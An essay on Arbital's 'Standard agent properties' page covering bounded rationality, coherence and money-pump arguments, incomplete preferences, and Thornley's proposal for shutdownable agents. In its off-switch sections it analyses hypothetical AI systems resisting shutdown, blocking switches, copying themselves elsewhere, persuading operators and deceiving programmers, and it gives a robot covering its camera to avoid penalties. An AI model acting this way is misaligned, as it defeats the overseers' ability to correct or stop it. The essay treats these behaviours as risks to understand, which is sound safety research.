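# Arbital's "Standard agent properties": what it assumes about advanced AI and how to test it

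## What the page says and where it came from

"Standard agent properties" is a short wiki page about what the word "agent" means in discussions of advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote most of it in 2015. The page defines an agent as a system that models the world, has preferences, and chooses actions by their expected consequences. Much of the writing on AI risk uses this definition to predict how a system will act when, for example, someone tries to switch it off or a rule stands between it and its goal. Those predictions apply to a real AI system only if it fits the definition closely enough.

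The page comes from Arbital, a website that Yudkowsky designed and a single programmer, Andreev, began to build in January 2015. Andreev's *Arbital postmortem* (2018) describes the plan as a better Wikipedia, in which each page would explain one concept and the software would string pages together into a course suited to the reader. That plan explains why the page is a terse list with links to longer discussions elsewhere. It was last edited on 18 December 2015, about when Arbital opened a private beta for MIRI. Few people besides Yudkowsky used the site heavily, and work on it stopped in 2017. In February 2025 LessWrong, a discussion forum with a long interest in AI risk, imported the public pages with MIRI's help. When the forum's team selected what it thought was the best of Yudkowsky's writing on Arbital, it put the parent page, "Advanced agent properties", in the top group but not "Standard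 agent properties". The page is minor, but it collects the assumptions on which several better-known pages depend.

### Boundedly rational agents

*Standard agent properties* (Yudkowsky, 2015) sorts the properties under three headings, of which "boundedly rational agents" is the most important. The phrase goes back to Herbert Simon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he wanted to replace the perfect rationality of "economic man" with behaviour that real organisms have the information and computing capacity to produce.

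Such an agent has a probabilistic model of the world. It gives the bridge a 90% chance of being open, where a simpler program would store "open". It also updates the model as observations arrive. The ideal way to do this is Bayesian inference, which multiplies the probability of every hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to what actually happened, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. For hypotheses about the real world, this needs far more computing power than any machine has, so the agent has to use a method that needs less.

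Bayesian inference also needs a prior, which is the set of probabilities the agent holds before it sees any evidence. The prior can determine whether an agent that follows Bayes' rule correctly learns anything from the evidence. *Inductive prior* (So8res, 2016) compares two priors for a coin that may be biased. One treats every sequence of heads and tails as equally likely, so an agent that has seen thirty heads in a row still gives the next head a probability of one half. The other leads to Laplace's rule of succession, which sets the probability of another head at (heads + 1) / (flips + 2). After thirty heads in a row, that is 31/32, or about 97%.

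Yudkowsky therefore assumes that the agent has some equivalent of Occam's razor, a prior that penalises complicated hypotheses. The purest version is Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction from the 1960s, which measures the complexity of a hypothesis by the length of the computer program needed to produce its predictions. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction* illustrates the need for such a prior with the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. Most people expect 13, because each number is the sum of the two before it, but infinitely many longer rules fit the same six numbers and predict a different seventh. Without a preference for the short rule, the agent could not use the first six numbers to predict the next.

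A reader of the original page asked whether the prior has to favour simplicity, or whether any consistent rule for choosing priors would do. The coin example doesn't answer this, because Laplace's rule comes from treating all possible biases of the coin as equally likely. But if the hypotheses are all possible programs, there are infinitely many of them, and their probabilities must add up to one. Any prior must therefore give vanishingly small probability to programs once they get long enough, so some preference for short programs is unavoidable. How strong that preference should be is a further assumption, which the page leaves open.

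The agent also has preferences over events or states of the world, and a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, can express them. Yudkowsky requires the preferences to be quantitative, because a ranking alone cannot be combined with probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok as a holiday, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. This person can choose either Bangkok for certain or a coin toss that gives Cardiff on heads and Amsterdam on tails. The ranking doesn't settle the choice, because it doesn't show how much they prefer Cardiff to Bangkok or Bangkok to Amsterdam.

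Amsterdam might have a utility of 0, Bangkok 0.75 and Cardiff 1. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For the coin toss that is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, which is less than 0.75, so the person should take Bangkok. If Bangkok were worth only 0.2, the person would still rank the cities in the same order but should take the coin toss. The figure of 0.75 means that the person finds Bangkok exactly as good as a gamble with a three-in-four chance of Cardiff and a one-in-four chance of Amsterdam. The scale is arbitrary (utilities of 1, 4 and 5 would lead to the same decisions), but the relative sizes of the gaps are not. Saying that an AI system has a utility function in this sense is therefore a claim about how it chooses among gambles, which is much stronger than saying that it favours some outcomes over others.

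The definition puts no limit on what the preferences are about. According to another comment preserved under Arbital's *Standard agent properties*, the definition includes agents that care only about their own sensory inputs, since those inputs are part of the state of the world. That seems right. A machine whose utility depends only on its camera's readings is as much a standard agent as one whose utility depends on whether the room in front of the camera is clean.

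The agent is also a consequentialist. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* uses this word for a mind that chooses an action because it forecasts that the action will lead to an outcome it prefers. This meaning is separate from the ethical theory. A chess program that searches many moves ahead is a consequentialist, but only within chess. People reason this way across unrelated domains. For example, someone might make a good move to win a game, win the game to win a tournament, use the prize money to rent a car, and drive the car to the supermarket for milk.

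Some processes produce similar results without forecasting. Natural selection gave spiders webs that catch prey, but it has no model of spiders or prey. A program that has learned to play Pong may just repeat whatever won last time. Arbital calls such processes "pseudoconsequentialist", and the difference becomes visible when the surroundings change. For example, human genes did not adjust when people took up birth control. This matters when judging an AI system, because one that repeats what worked in training can look just like one that plans, as long as the situation stays familiar.

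The agent acts in real time in a noisy, uncertain environment. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Bounded agent*, adds that the environment is bigger than the agent and keeps changing while the agent deliberates. The agent's hardware is limited to whatever fits into one Hubble volume, roughly the observable universe. Even so, a bounded agent cannot examine every possible action, and outside very simple cases it will not find the one with the highest expected utility. This makes the definition realistic but somewhat hard to test, because one bad decision can't show that a system is not a standard agent. The system may just have missed the better option. Evidence that it is not a standard agent would have to be a pattern of choices that limited computing power and limited information do not explain.

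Yudkowsky (2016), in *Advanced nonagent*, sets the same properties in motion as a loop of five steps. Here is the loop for someone who has to catch a train at nine:

1. Observe reality. The traffic report mentions a crash near the bridge, and the sky is dark.
2. Build a model from the observations. The bus will probably be slow, and it will rain.
3. Forecast the effects of the options. The bus has a 60% chance of arriving in time. The bicycle has a 90% chance, but the rider will get soaked.
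4. Choose by utility. Say that catching the train dry is worth 1, catching it wet 0.8, and missing it 0. The bus then has an expected utility of 0.6 and the bicycle 0.72.
5. Carry out the choice, and get on the bicycle.

Then the loop starts over. A flat tyre on the way is a new observation that changes the model and the forecasts, and may make a taxi the best option.

A program need not complete the loop. A traffic map stops after the second step, and a route planner recommends a journey without making it. Yudkowsky calls a powerful program that carries out only some of the steps an "advanced nonagent", but doesn't insist on reserving the word "agent" for pure cases. He talks about agents because the loop seems to be a natural way to divide the subject, and the alternatives are clumsier to describe. That is a reason to find the concept useful, but it doesn't show that the AI systems people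 build will carry out the whole loop.

### Economic agents and naturalistic agents

Yudkowsky lists under "economic agents" what such a system does in a world of scarce resources and other minds. It makes efficient use of limited resources such as time, money or negentropy (roughly, the physical order that any machine uses up as it runs). When something blocks one path to a goal, it looks for another path. It predicts what other agents will do, and tries to coordinate with them, manipulate them or hinder them, whichever serves its own goals. It also plans around rewards and penalties, sometimes in ways that the people who set them did not foresee. For example, a cleaning robot that loses points for every mess its camera records could avoid the penalty by covering the camera instead of cleaning the room.

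One reader first took "economic agent" to mean a participant in a market, then decided it meant something closer to *homo economicus*, which fits the list better. Most of the economic list follows from the bounded-rationality properties if the agent is reasonably competent. An agent that chooses by consequences and has an accurate model of a locked door will consider the window. A weak planner with a poor model might satisfy every item under "boundedly rational agents" and still not consider the window, so the economic list assumes some further competence, but the amount is unspecified.

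"Naturalistic agents" are part of the universe they act on and are made of the same stuff as everything else in it. Their uncertainty about the environment is uncertainty about which physical universe contains them. Some of their possible actions would alter their own sensors, motors or thinking hardware. Powerful ones may build other agents or spread their thinking onto outside computers. An agent's sensing, thinking and acting may also be scattered over many machines instead of contained in a small body in one place.

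A reader objected that "naturalistic" describes an agent's situation, not its beliefs. A mind convinced that it was an immaterial soul would still be a naturalistic agent if it ran on atoms. Nearly every other item on the list also describes the agent's situation. The item about uncertainty reads more naturally as a claim about how the agent thinks, but the page does not resolve the ambiguity. The distinction matters in practice because every AI system is naturalistic in that it runs on physical hardware, but only a system that represents this fact can make plans that involve its own hardware.

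*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why being part of the world also causes problems for the Bayesian ideal. It contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold the whole game in his head, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Bayesian inference starts with a set of complete possible worlds and rules out those that the evidence contradicts. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she cannot store even one complete and correct candidate, and several of the guarantees that make Bayesian inference attractive assume that the true world is in the set. The less demanding method that a bounded agent needs therefore can't be just a rough version of the ideal. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) works on stating such failures precisely and proving that they occur, using a variant of AIXI, a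 mathematical model of an agent like Alexei. Physical agents are still possible. People live inside the world too and, as Demski and Garrabrant remark, have no difficulty choosing ten dollars over five, but nobody yet has a satisfactory theory of how they do it.

### Standard and advanced agents

"Standard" describes the kind of system, while "advanced" describes how capable it is. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* deliberately defines "advanced" loosely, as powerful enough that alignment, the problem of getting an AI to want what its makers intend, becomes a serious concern. The main example is an AI that resists being shut down. To do this, it would need to know that it is a computer, that it has an off-switch, and that its goals are less likely to be achieved if someone switches it off. It would also need to reason from goals back to actions across many domains. Arbital judged that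 the algorithms of the mid-2010s were nowhere near this point.

A chess program that searches ahead goes through the agent's loop but poses no alignment problem, because its world is a board with 64 squares. A program could also be very powerful and skip part of the loop. Still, standard and advanced agent properties overlap more than their names suggest. Arbital files "Standard agent properties" as a sub-topic of "Advanced agent properties", and consequentialism appears on both pages, as part of what makes something an agent and as one of the abilities that make an agent advanced. Consequentialism becomes worrying mostly when the system can trace consequences across many different domains.

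"Standard agent properties" defines the properties but doesn't argue that any AI system will have them. Yudkowsky refers the reader to two other pages for that argument, "Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized" and "Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent". He writes cautiously that sufficiently intelligent agents "will appear to us as boundedly rational agents in some sense". This claim is about how such systems will look from outside, and it covers only the bounded-rationality properties. He cites no supporting pages for the economic and naturalistic lists.

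## Does optimisation make an agent's preferences coherent?

An agent has coherent preferences if its choices can all be read as maximising the expected value of a single utility function. In Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, Yudkowsky argues that advanced AI will at least look like this to us. The argument borrows a premise from Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, and in full it runs as follows:

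1. An agent with incoherent preferences will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, a course of action that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.
2. Strong, general optimisation removes dominated behaviour when a better alternative is cheap to find.
3. An AI powerful enough to affect whether humanity survives will have gone through strong, general optimisation.
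4. So people will not be able to predict any particular incoherence in such an AI.

Optimisation here means anything that pushes behaviour towards better results, including a training process, a programmer fixing faults or the AI rewriting itself. Yudkowsky put the probability of premise 3 at 75%. He thinks that the practical ways of building a powerful AI involve a great deal of optimisation, and that a powerful AI would then optimise itself. To avoid both, someone would have to run known algorithms with a lot of computing power and then stop the result from modifying itself or building other agents. The optimisation also has to be general. Dijkstra's algorithm for finding the shortest route through a network is highly optimised, but only for that one job, which is no reason to think it has coherent preferences about anything else.

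### How incoherence wastes money

Someone prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco and Berkeley to San Jose, and will pay $50 for a taxi to whichever city they like better than the one they are in. Three rides later they are back where they started and have spent $150.

Yudkowsky's other example simplifies a puzzle known as the Allais paradox, and the mistake is harder to spot. It involves two separate choices:

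| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |
| Choice 2 | 10% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 9% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

Most people pick A in choice 1 and B in choice 2. Each pick is reasonable on its own, but no utility function is consistent with both. Since the scale is arbitrary, let u($0) = 0 and u($1M) = 1. Picking the certain million means 1 > 0.9 × u($5M), so u($5M) must be below 10/9. Picking the 9% chance of $5 million means 0.09 × u($5M) > 0.1 × 1, so u($5M) must be above 10/9.

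To turn this into a loss, Yudkowsky uses a game in which two ten-sided dice produce a number from 00 to 99 and a switch selects which option in choice 2 the player gets. The player wins $1 million on 90 to 99 if the switch is at A, or $5 million on 91 to 99 if it is at B.

1. The switch starts at A. The player prefers B, and pays one cent to move it.
2. The first die gives the tens digit. Unless it is a 9, the player wins nothing at either setting.
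3. If it is a 9, A now pays $1 million for certain and B has a 90% chance of paying $5 million. This is choice 1, where the player prefers A, so the player pays another cent to move the switch back.

The player has paid two cents to put the switch back where it was. Even if the first die isn't a 9, the first cent was wasted. The player would have done better to leave the switch alone, whatever the dice showed.

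A player who saw the later offer coming could avoid this, for example by paying the first cent and refusing to pay the second. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson accepts that such foresight blocks the standard money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but leave it with less than it started with. He then constructs other money pumps that work on agents who look ahead. He also argues against escaping by making a plan and sticking to it, which philosophers call resolute choice.

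### The completeness axiom

The taxi passenger and the dice player always know which of two options they prefer. Other agents may not, and this is the weakest point in premise 1.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms. The axioms concern lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities:

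- **Completeness.** For any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, when the alternative in both cases is the same Z.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

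The taxi passenger violates transitivity and the dice player violates independence. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who posts as EJT, pointed out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that the results people cite for premise 1 do not establish it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects expected utility to the axioms, but it doesn't show that an agent that breaks them will pursue dominated strategies. The same is true of Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem. The Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem involves dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. Gustafsson does offer a money pump for each axiom, but his arguments for the other three assume completeness, so his case depends heavily on his argument for completeness.

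Thornley argues that an agent can have incomplete preferences even if it always has to choose, because there are two ways to lack a preference. One is indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gains an extra dollar. The other is a preferential gap, a lack of preference that persists when one of the options gets slightly better. For example, a person might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none when someone adds a dollar to the egg. No utility function can represent this gap. It would have to assign the same number to the egg, the album, and the egg plus a dollar, yet the person prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone.

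The money pump for completeness uses three options: the egg (A), the egg minus a dollar (A-minus), and the album (B). The agent prefers A to A-minus but has a gap between B and each of the other two.

1. The agent has A and can swap it for B. It has no preference, so it may accept.
2. Now it has B and can swap it for A-minus. Again it has no preference, so it may accept.
3. It ends up with A-minus, when it could have kept A.

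Thornley's escape is a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option the agent has already turned down. Here is the same sequence for an agent that follows it:

1. The agent swaps A for B. It has now turned down A.
2. It gets the offer of A-minus, which is worse than A, so the policy rules it out.
3. It keeps B, which is not worse than A, and has lost nothing.

The policy didn't make the agent act against its preferences, since the agent never preferred A-minus to B. Thornley shows that the policy never does this if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can work out what it would do later. The policy could force the agent to take a worse option at the second step only if every option there were worse than what it turned down at the first. An agent that looked ahead would then never have gone to the second step.

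Gustafsson objects that a rational choice depends only on what the agent can still get, so once A is gone, it gives the agent no reason to refuse A-minus. This may be right about rationality, but the prediction that advanced agents will have coherent preferences depends on their not following a policy of refusing options worse than ones they turned down earlier. An agent that remembers what it turned down could easily follow that policy, which is enough to cast doubt on the prediction even if rationality doesn't require the policy.

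### Would an agent fill in its own gaps?

Some of Thornley's critics replied that coherence theorems do exist, since von Neumann and Morgenstern's is a real theorem about a kind of coherence. One commenter also proved a small theorem directly from the absence of money pumps. It assumes that an agent has a price for every switch between two states of the world. If the agent would pay to go from the first state to the second, and from the second to the third, then it must demand payment to go back to the first. Otherwise someone could take its money by leading it in a circle. The proof is correct, but an agent with a price for every switch already has complete preferences, and the result is a form of transitivity, which is much weaker than expected utility maximisation. The title of Thornley's post was provocative, but he seems to be right on the substance, because nobody in the exchange produced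 a theorem that goes from avoiding dominated strategies alone to maximising expected utility.

John Wentworth and David Lorell replied in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent with preferential gaps has a reason to get rid of them. Their example is a pair of people, John and David, who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap to anchovy and David vetoes any swap away from it, so the pair has a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other two.

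Before any offers arrive, John and David could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto. If one kind of offer is much more common than the other, the contract might be a bad deal for one of them. Wentworth and Lorell therefore make it random, choosing the probability of giving up each veto so that the pair ends up with anchovy exactly as often as before. The only change is that they have pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which suits both. The contract also, in effect, completes the pair's preferences. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a single agent with gaps of this kind in its preferences would have the same incentive to commit itself to filling them.

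They list several problems with their own argument. John and David ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract, which is odd for a single mind, though less odd if a designer or a training process sets the preferences in advance. John and David also have to agree about which offers are likely to come. Thornley mainly objected that the example covers only one way of acting on incomplete preferences, the veto. An agent that looked ahead could accept anchovy on the way to pepperoni without completing its preferences.

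Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) supports Thornley with proofs. Petersen's agent considers the plans that no other available plan beats, and discards any that another of these plans beat earlier on. Under fairly mild assumptions, such as preferences that stay stable over time, the agent never follows a dominated plan, even when it is uncertain about what will happen. Petersen then asks whether the agent would gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete, a worry he calls "trammelling". If the agent doesn't know what choices lie ahead, and no new options appear, the gaps in its preferences do not close at all. If new options do appear, there is a permanent limit on how far the gaps can close.

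Wentworth was not convinced that this is the right thing to measure. Petersen counts a gap as open as long as several plans were acceptable at the outset, but once the agent has picked a plan and is carrying it out, it may act just like an agent with complete preferences. Another commenter gave the example of an agent that can trade A for B, and then B for A-plus, a slightly better version of A. An agent that looks ahead will reliably make the first trade, although it has no preference between A and B. Petersen answered that the agent is still free to stop at B, and agreed that avoiding dominated plans isn't enough to make an AI accept being switched off. The proofs refute the claim that incomplete preferences must lead to dominated behaviour, but they are less reassuring to a designer who wants a particular gap to affect what the agent does.

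In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell tried to show that coherence doesn't depend on trades or swindlers. In their setting, nothing is random and the agent cares only about the final state of the world. Suppose an agent can move from any state to any other at each step but always stays where it is. If this behaviour is optimal, state 1 must be at least as good as state 2, because an agent that starts in state 1 stays there. An agent that starts in state 2 also stays there, so the two states must be equally good, and the same reasoning applies to every pair. The behaviour is therefore not optimal for any goal that ranks one final state above another.

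The theorem has content only because it counts final states alone. If a utility function could also reward each step along the way, any behaviour would maximise some utility function. But a commenter on the theorem asked why we should expect a superintelligence to care only about final states. The theorem also doesn't allow for preferential gaps. If the agent that stays put has a preferential gap between every pair of states, no assignment of numbers to the states explains its behaviour, yet it hasn't lost anything it wanted. The proof also fails when the agent is unsure which state it is in, as any real agent would be.

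### How strong is the pressure?

Premise 2 has had less attention. *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (Bales 2025) argues that removing every exploitable preference may not be worth the trouble. Companies face stiff competition, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, then the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Either these circular preferences rarely harm the company or voting has advantages that make up for the harm.

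Bales thinks something similar could hold for AI. A money pump does no harm unless someone runs it, and anyone who wants to exploit an AI could lie to it instead. Full coherence also takes computation and effort that the AI could otherwise put into something else, such as understanding the stock market. Using self-modification to become coherent has a drawback too. An AI that prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X might build a successor that breaks the circle by preferring X to Z. The successor will pay to get X instead of Z, which the original AI would consider paying for a worse outcome.

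An agent that violates continuity might pay one cent to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, and also one cent to avoid any smaller risk of it, however tiny. This looks excessive, but each payment does reduce the risk, so it isn't a guaranteed loss, and a money pump can't rule out such preferences.

Bales ends up with the weaker prediction that optimisation will push AI systems towards something like expected utility maximisation, especially in situations they often meet. Grace (2021) had already defended roughly this version of the coherence arguments in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, treating them as evidence of a pressure towards coherence rather than proof that agents will be coherent. This version seems much easier to defend than premise 1, but it is less useful for judging a particular system because it doesn't specify how far optimisation has moved that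 system towards maximising expected utility.

The way developers collect preference data for alignment may also push AI systems towards completeness, independently of money pumps. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that developers generally make people choose between two answers, with no way to say that they can't compare them. If so, a trained system might have fewer gaps in its preferences than the people it learned from, because the data didn't record theirs. The paper treats this way of collecting data as a flaw in current alignment methods and argues for dropping completeness when there are several competing utilities.

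### Using the gap to keep an AI shutdownable

Thornley wants to give AI systems incomplete preferences on purpose. *The Shutdown Problem* presents this as a way to make agents that are useful but do not resist being switched off, and he developed the idea further in 2025. He calls a possible "life" of the agent, from start to shutdown, a trajectory. The agent should have preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between any two of different lengths.

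If an agent were exactly indifferent between a short life and a long one, any small improvement to the long one would give it a reason to resist shutdown. If it instead had a preferential gap between them, a small improvement would not create a preference. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent will maximise expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of the different lengths. It acts roughly as a person might if they were certain they couldn't change their chance of dying at any given moment.

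For example, an AI that wants paperclips might be able to raise its chance of running for a long time from 50% to 90% by using one paperclip's worth of resources to block its off-switch.

| | Paperclips in a short life | Paperclips in a long life | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 5 | 100 | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 100 = 52.5 |
| Block the switch | 4 | 99 | 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 99 = 89.5 |

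An ordinary maximiser of expected paperclips blocks the switch. Thornley's agent compares only lives of the same length. Blocking the switch leaves it with one fewer paperclip whether its life is short or long, so it leaves the switch alone. This approach is attractive because it works even if the developers failed to give the AI the goals they intended; the example doesn't depend on paperclips being a good thing to want.

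To train such an agent, Thornley would give it less reward when it keeps choosing trajectories of the same length, and prevent it from observing or remembering its earlier choices. The best it can do then is to choose between lengths at random, which is what he means by lacking a preference. He and his colleagues found that the method worked well on simple reinforcement learning agents. Those agents couldn't rewrite their own preferences, so we can't tell from this result whether a far more capable agent would keep the gap. Thornley again replies that the agent can avoid money pumps by making a plan and sticking to it, so it doesn't need to complete its preferences. If Wentworth and Lorell are right about the incentive to fill in gaps, the proposal has a serious problem, as they concluded themselves.

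### Yudkowsky's caveats

Yudkowsky's claim was weaker than many later versions of the argument. Arbital states that no bounded agent can be perfectly coherent. For example, an agent might assign a lower probability to a mathematical statement than to the same statement combined with a helpful lemma, because the lemma makes a proof easier to see. This is incoherent because two statements can't be more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. Yudkowsky expects that people won't be able to predict any large error of this sort, since any error simple enough for us to foresee is also easy enough for the agent to fix.

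He also lists ways the argument could fail. The process that produces an AI might reliably overlook some kind of incoherence, and the AI might then tolerate it in itself. There could be a better alternative to probability theory and decision theory that nobody has discovered. There are so many possible designs for a mind that he expects at least some highly optimised ones to depart from the pattern. And some predictable incoherence might do the agent no harm, so nothing would remove it. An agent with preferential gaps and Thornley's policy appears to be an example of this last possibility, which he described eight years before Thornley's post.

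Yudkowsky thought it might be possible, though difficult, to deliberately build an incoherent agent for safety. The designers would have to counter both the pressures towards coherence that produce the agent and any that it applies to itself. He also wrote that a safe development method should not rely on an advanced agent becoming coherent as a "load bearing premise" unless there are further safeguards.

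## Do these properties make an AI dangerous?

The best-known argument that they do is about the off-switch. Staying on helps with nearly every goal, so an AI that plans ahead has a reason to resist shutdown. Here are the steps, with the property that each one uses:

| Step | Property it uses |
|---|---|
| 1. The AI prefers some future outcomes to others. | Preferences over outcomes |
| 2. It forecasts what its options would lead to, and takes the one with the best forecast. | Consequentialism |
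| 3. It knows that it runs on a computer and that people can switch the computer off. | Being a naturalistic agent, and knowing it |
| 4. It sees that the outcomes it prefers are less likely if it is off. | An accurate model of the world |
| 5. It finds a way to stay on, and looks for another if something blocks the first. | Economic competence across many domains |

Arbital lists avoiding shutdown, building other agents and deceiving the programmers as instrumental strategies, which are steps that help with many different final goals. These strategies threaten people only if the AI's goals conflict with theirs and it is capable enough to get its way. Neither condition is a standard agent property, so a system can have all the standard properties and still be harmless.

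### What the off-switch argument needs

The usual illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants there to be as many paperclips as possible. People often say that it would try to make itself smarter. Arbital spells out four assumptions behind that prediction:

1. The AI can forecast what will happen if it improves itself and if it doesn't.
2. It forecasts more paperclips in the first case than in the second.
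3. It ranks outcomes by how many paperclips they contain.
4. It takes the action that it predicts will lead to more paperclips.

The same assumptions imply that an AI would try to stay on, but any of them could be false. The first is false if the AI has never represented its own off-switch. The second is false if the owners plan to replace the AI with a machine that makes paperclips twice as fast, because the AI then gets more paperclips by letting them switch it off.

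None of the four requires perfectly coherent preferences. Suppose an AI prefers red paperclips to blue, blue to green and green to red, but prefers any paperclip to none. A swindler could exploit it by trading it around this cycle repeatedly, but it would still protect its off-switch if being off meant no paperclips at all. Incoherence helps only if it affects the AI's preferences about being shut down, as in Thornley's proposal for an agent with no preference between running for a short time and running for a long time.

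An AI may learn to avoid shutdown even if it can't forecast. According to Arbital, reasoning about instrumental strategies generally requires at least pseudoconsequentialism, in which a system repeats what worked before. Suppose a developer trains a cleaning robot by trial and error in a building where passers-by sometimes press the off button on its back. When the robot happens to keep its back to the wall, nobody can reach the button, so it cleans for longer and earns more reward. Training strengthens the habit, and the robot ends up avoiding shutdown without knowing what shutdown is. However, it has only the habits that worked in training, while an AI that forecasts can find a new strategy the first time it needs one.

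Staying on doesn't help with every goal, and Alex Turner has tried to make "nearly every" precise. Suppose a machine can end up in any of ten final states, one of which is "off". If we pick its goal at random, so that each state is equally likely to be its favourite, "off" will be the favourite in only one case out of ten. Turner proved more general results of this kind for agents that give enough weight to the distant future. Developers don't pick goals at random, though, so we can't use these results to work out how likely a trained AI is to have a goal that makes it resist shutdown.

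Arbital also limits the argument to strategies among the options that the AI can effectively search. A chess program that plays far better than any human doesn't close other programs to free up memory, because it searches only legal chess moves. An AI with access to a whole computer network has many more options to search. If its developers forbid one strategy, it may just turn to the next best, which is often very similar. For example, if they stop it from disabling the switch, it might copy itself to another machine or persuade the operator not to press the switch.

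Arbital notes that an AI might have a rough grasp of the big picture before it has the detailed knowledge needed to act on it. For example, it could understand that its programmers have power over it well before it knew enough about internet security to escape them. It would then have a reason to resist shutdown but no good way to do so.

### Does coherence lead to goals?

The off-switch argument assumes that the AI prefers some outcomes to others. Some people have tried to derive this assumption from coherence. They reason that a very capable AI will be coherent, so it will maximise expected utility, so it will pursue goals in the world and resist anyone who gets in its way.

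Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that the last step doesn't follow. Suppose a utility function U(h, a) equals 1 if the system would in fact take action a after h, the history of everything that has happened so far, and 0 otherwise. A robot that just twitches because a random number generator drives its motors scores 1 at every moment, and no other action would score more. The robot maximises this utility function perfectly, yet it gathers no resources and doesn't guard its off-switch.

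The construction needs an adjustment if someone can stop the robot. If the robot received 1 for every correct twitch, it could get a higher total by pausing once to block its off switch and then twitching for another ten years. The utility function therefore has to give it 0 forever after its first departure from the prescribed sequence. The objection works with that change, but the change also shows how artificial the utility function has to be.

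Shah also considered a world with no uncertainty, where an AI can predict everything perfectly. If advanced AI is dangerous in our world, it should be dangerous there too. But without probabilities, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies almost nothing beyond transitivity, and it would be very odd if transitivity alone implied a catastrophe. Shah did not deny that people would build AI that pursues goals, but argued that the reasons to expect this have to come from facts about how people build AI.

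In 2019 Richard Ngo, who also works on AI safety, asked whether the utility function assigns numbers to states, which are snapshots of the world at one moment, or to trajectories, which are whole histories. If trajectories count, the passenger who pays for three taxis and ends up back at the start may enjoy going round in circles, and no behaviour is incoherent. If only states count, the definition excludes some sensible goals, such as writing a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. No snapshot can show whether the writer succeeded, since the records from earlier years could be missing or false.

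Ngo found further problems with judging coherence from behaviour. The passenger never returns to exactly the same state, because they are older and remember the ride. An observer also doesn't know what the system believes, and strange enough beliefs can justify any finite series of actions. Ngo concluded that formal coherence predicts real systems' behaviour poorly, and preferred to talk about goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgement.

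A natural reply is that training doesn't produce utility functions at random. If developers reward an AI for results, training will tend to remove a habit of going round in circles. This is a good reply, but it depends on what developers reward, so Shah's point still holds.

Grace replied to Shah that coherence arguments can change the probability of a behaviour without ruling anything out. She also argued that they apply to what goes on inside a system, which an observer may not see. In her example, two couples are sitting in parked cars. The first couple are enjoying the view. The second couple want to go out, but one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their argument.

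She describes three ways in which incoherence could lead to change:

- The agent has a reason to reform its own preferences.
- The designers or the training process have a reason to make it more coherent.
- Coherent agents have an advantage when they compete with incoherent ones.

For example, an assistant bot buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then gets $1 off by agreeing that the owner will go only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6, which is $1 more than at first, and can't go to the morning classes. The bot's goal could have been exactly this series of purchases, but much more likely its goals are for the owner to have both money and a good membership, and it weighs the two inconsistently. If so, the bot and its makers both have a reason to fix the inconsistency.

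Grace expects such repairs to leave an agent with roughly the goals it started with and less internal conflict. An agent that sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen will probably settle on a rate in between, and is unlikely to start to value some exact sequence of trades. It will also pursue its goals more effectively because it wastes less. Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and notes that humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

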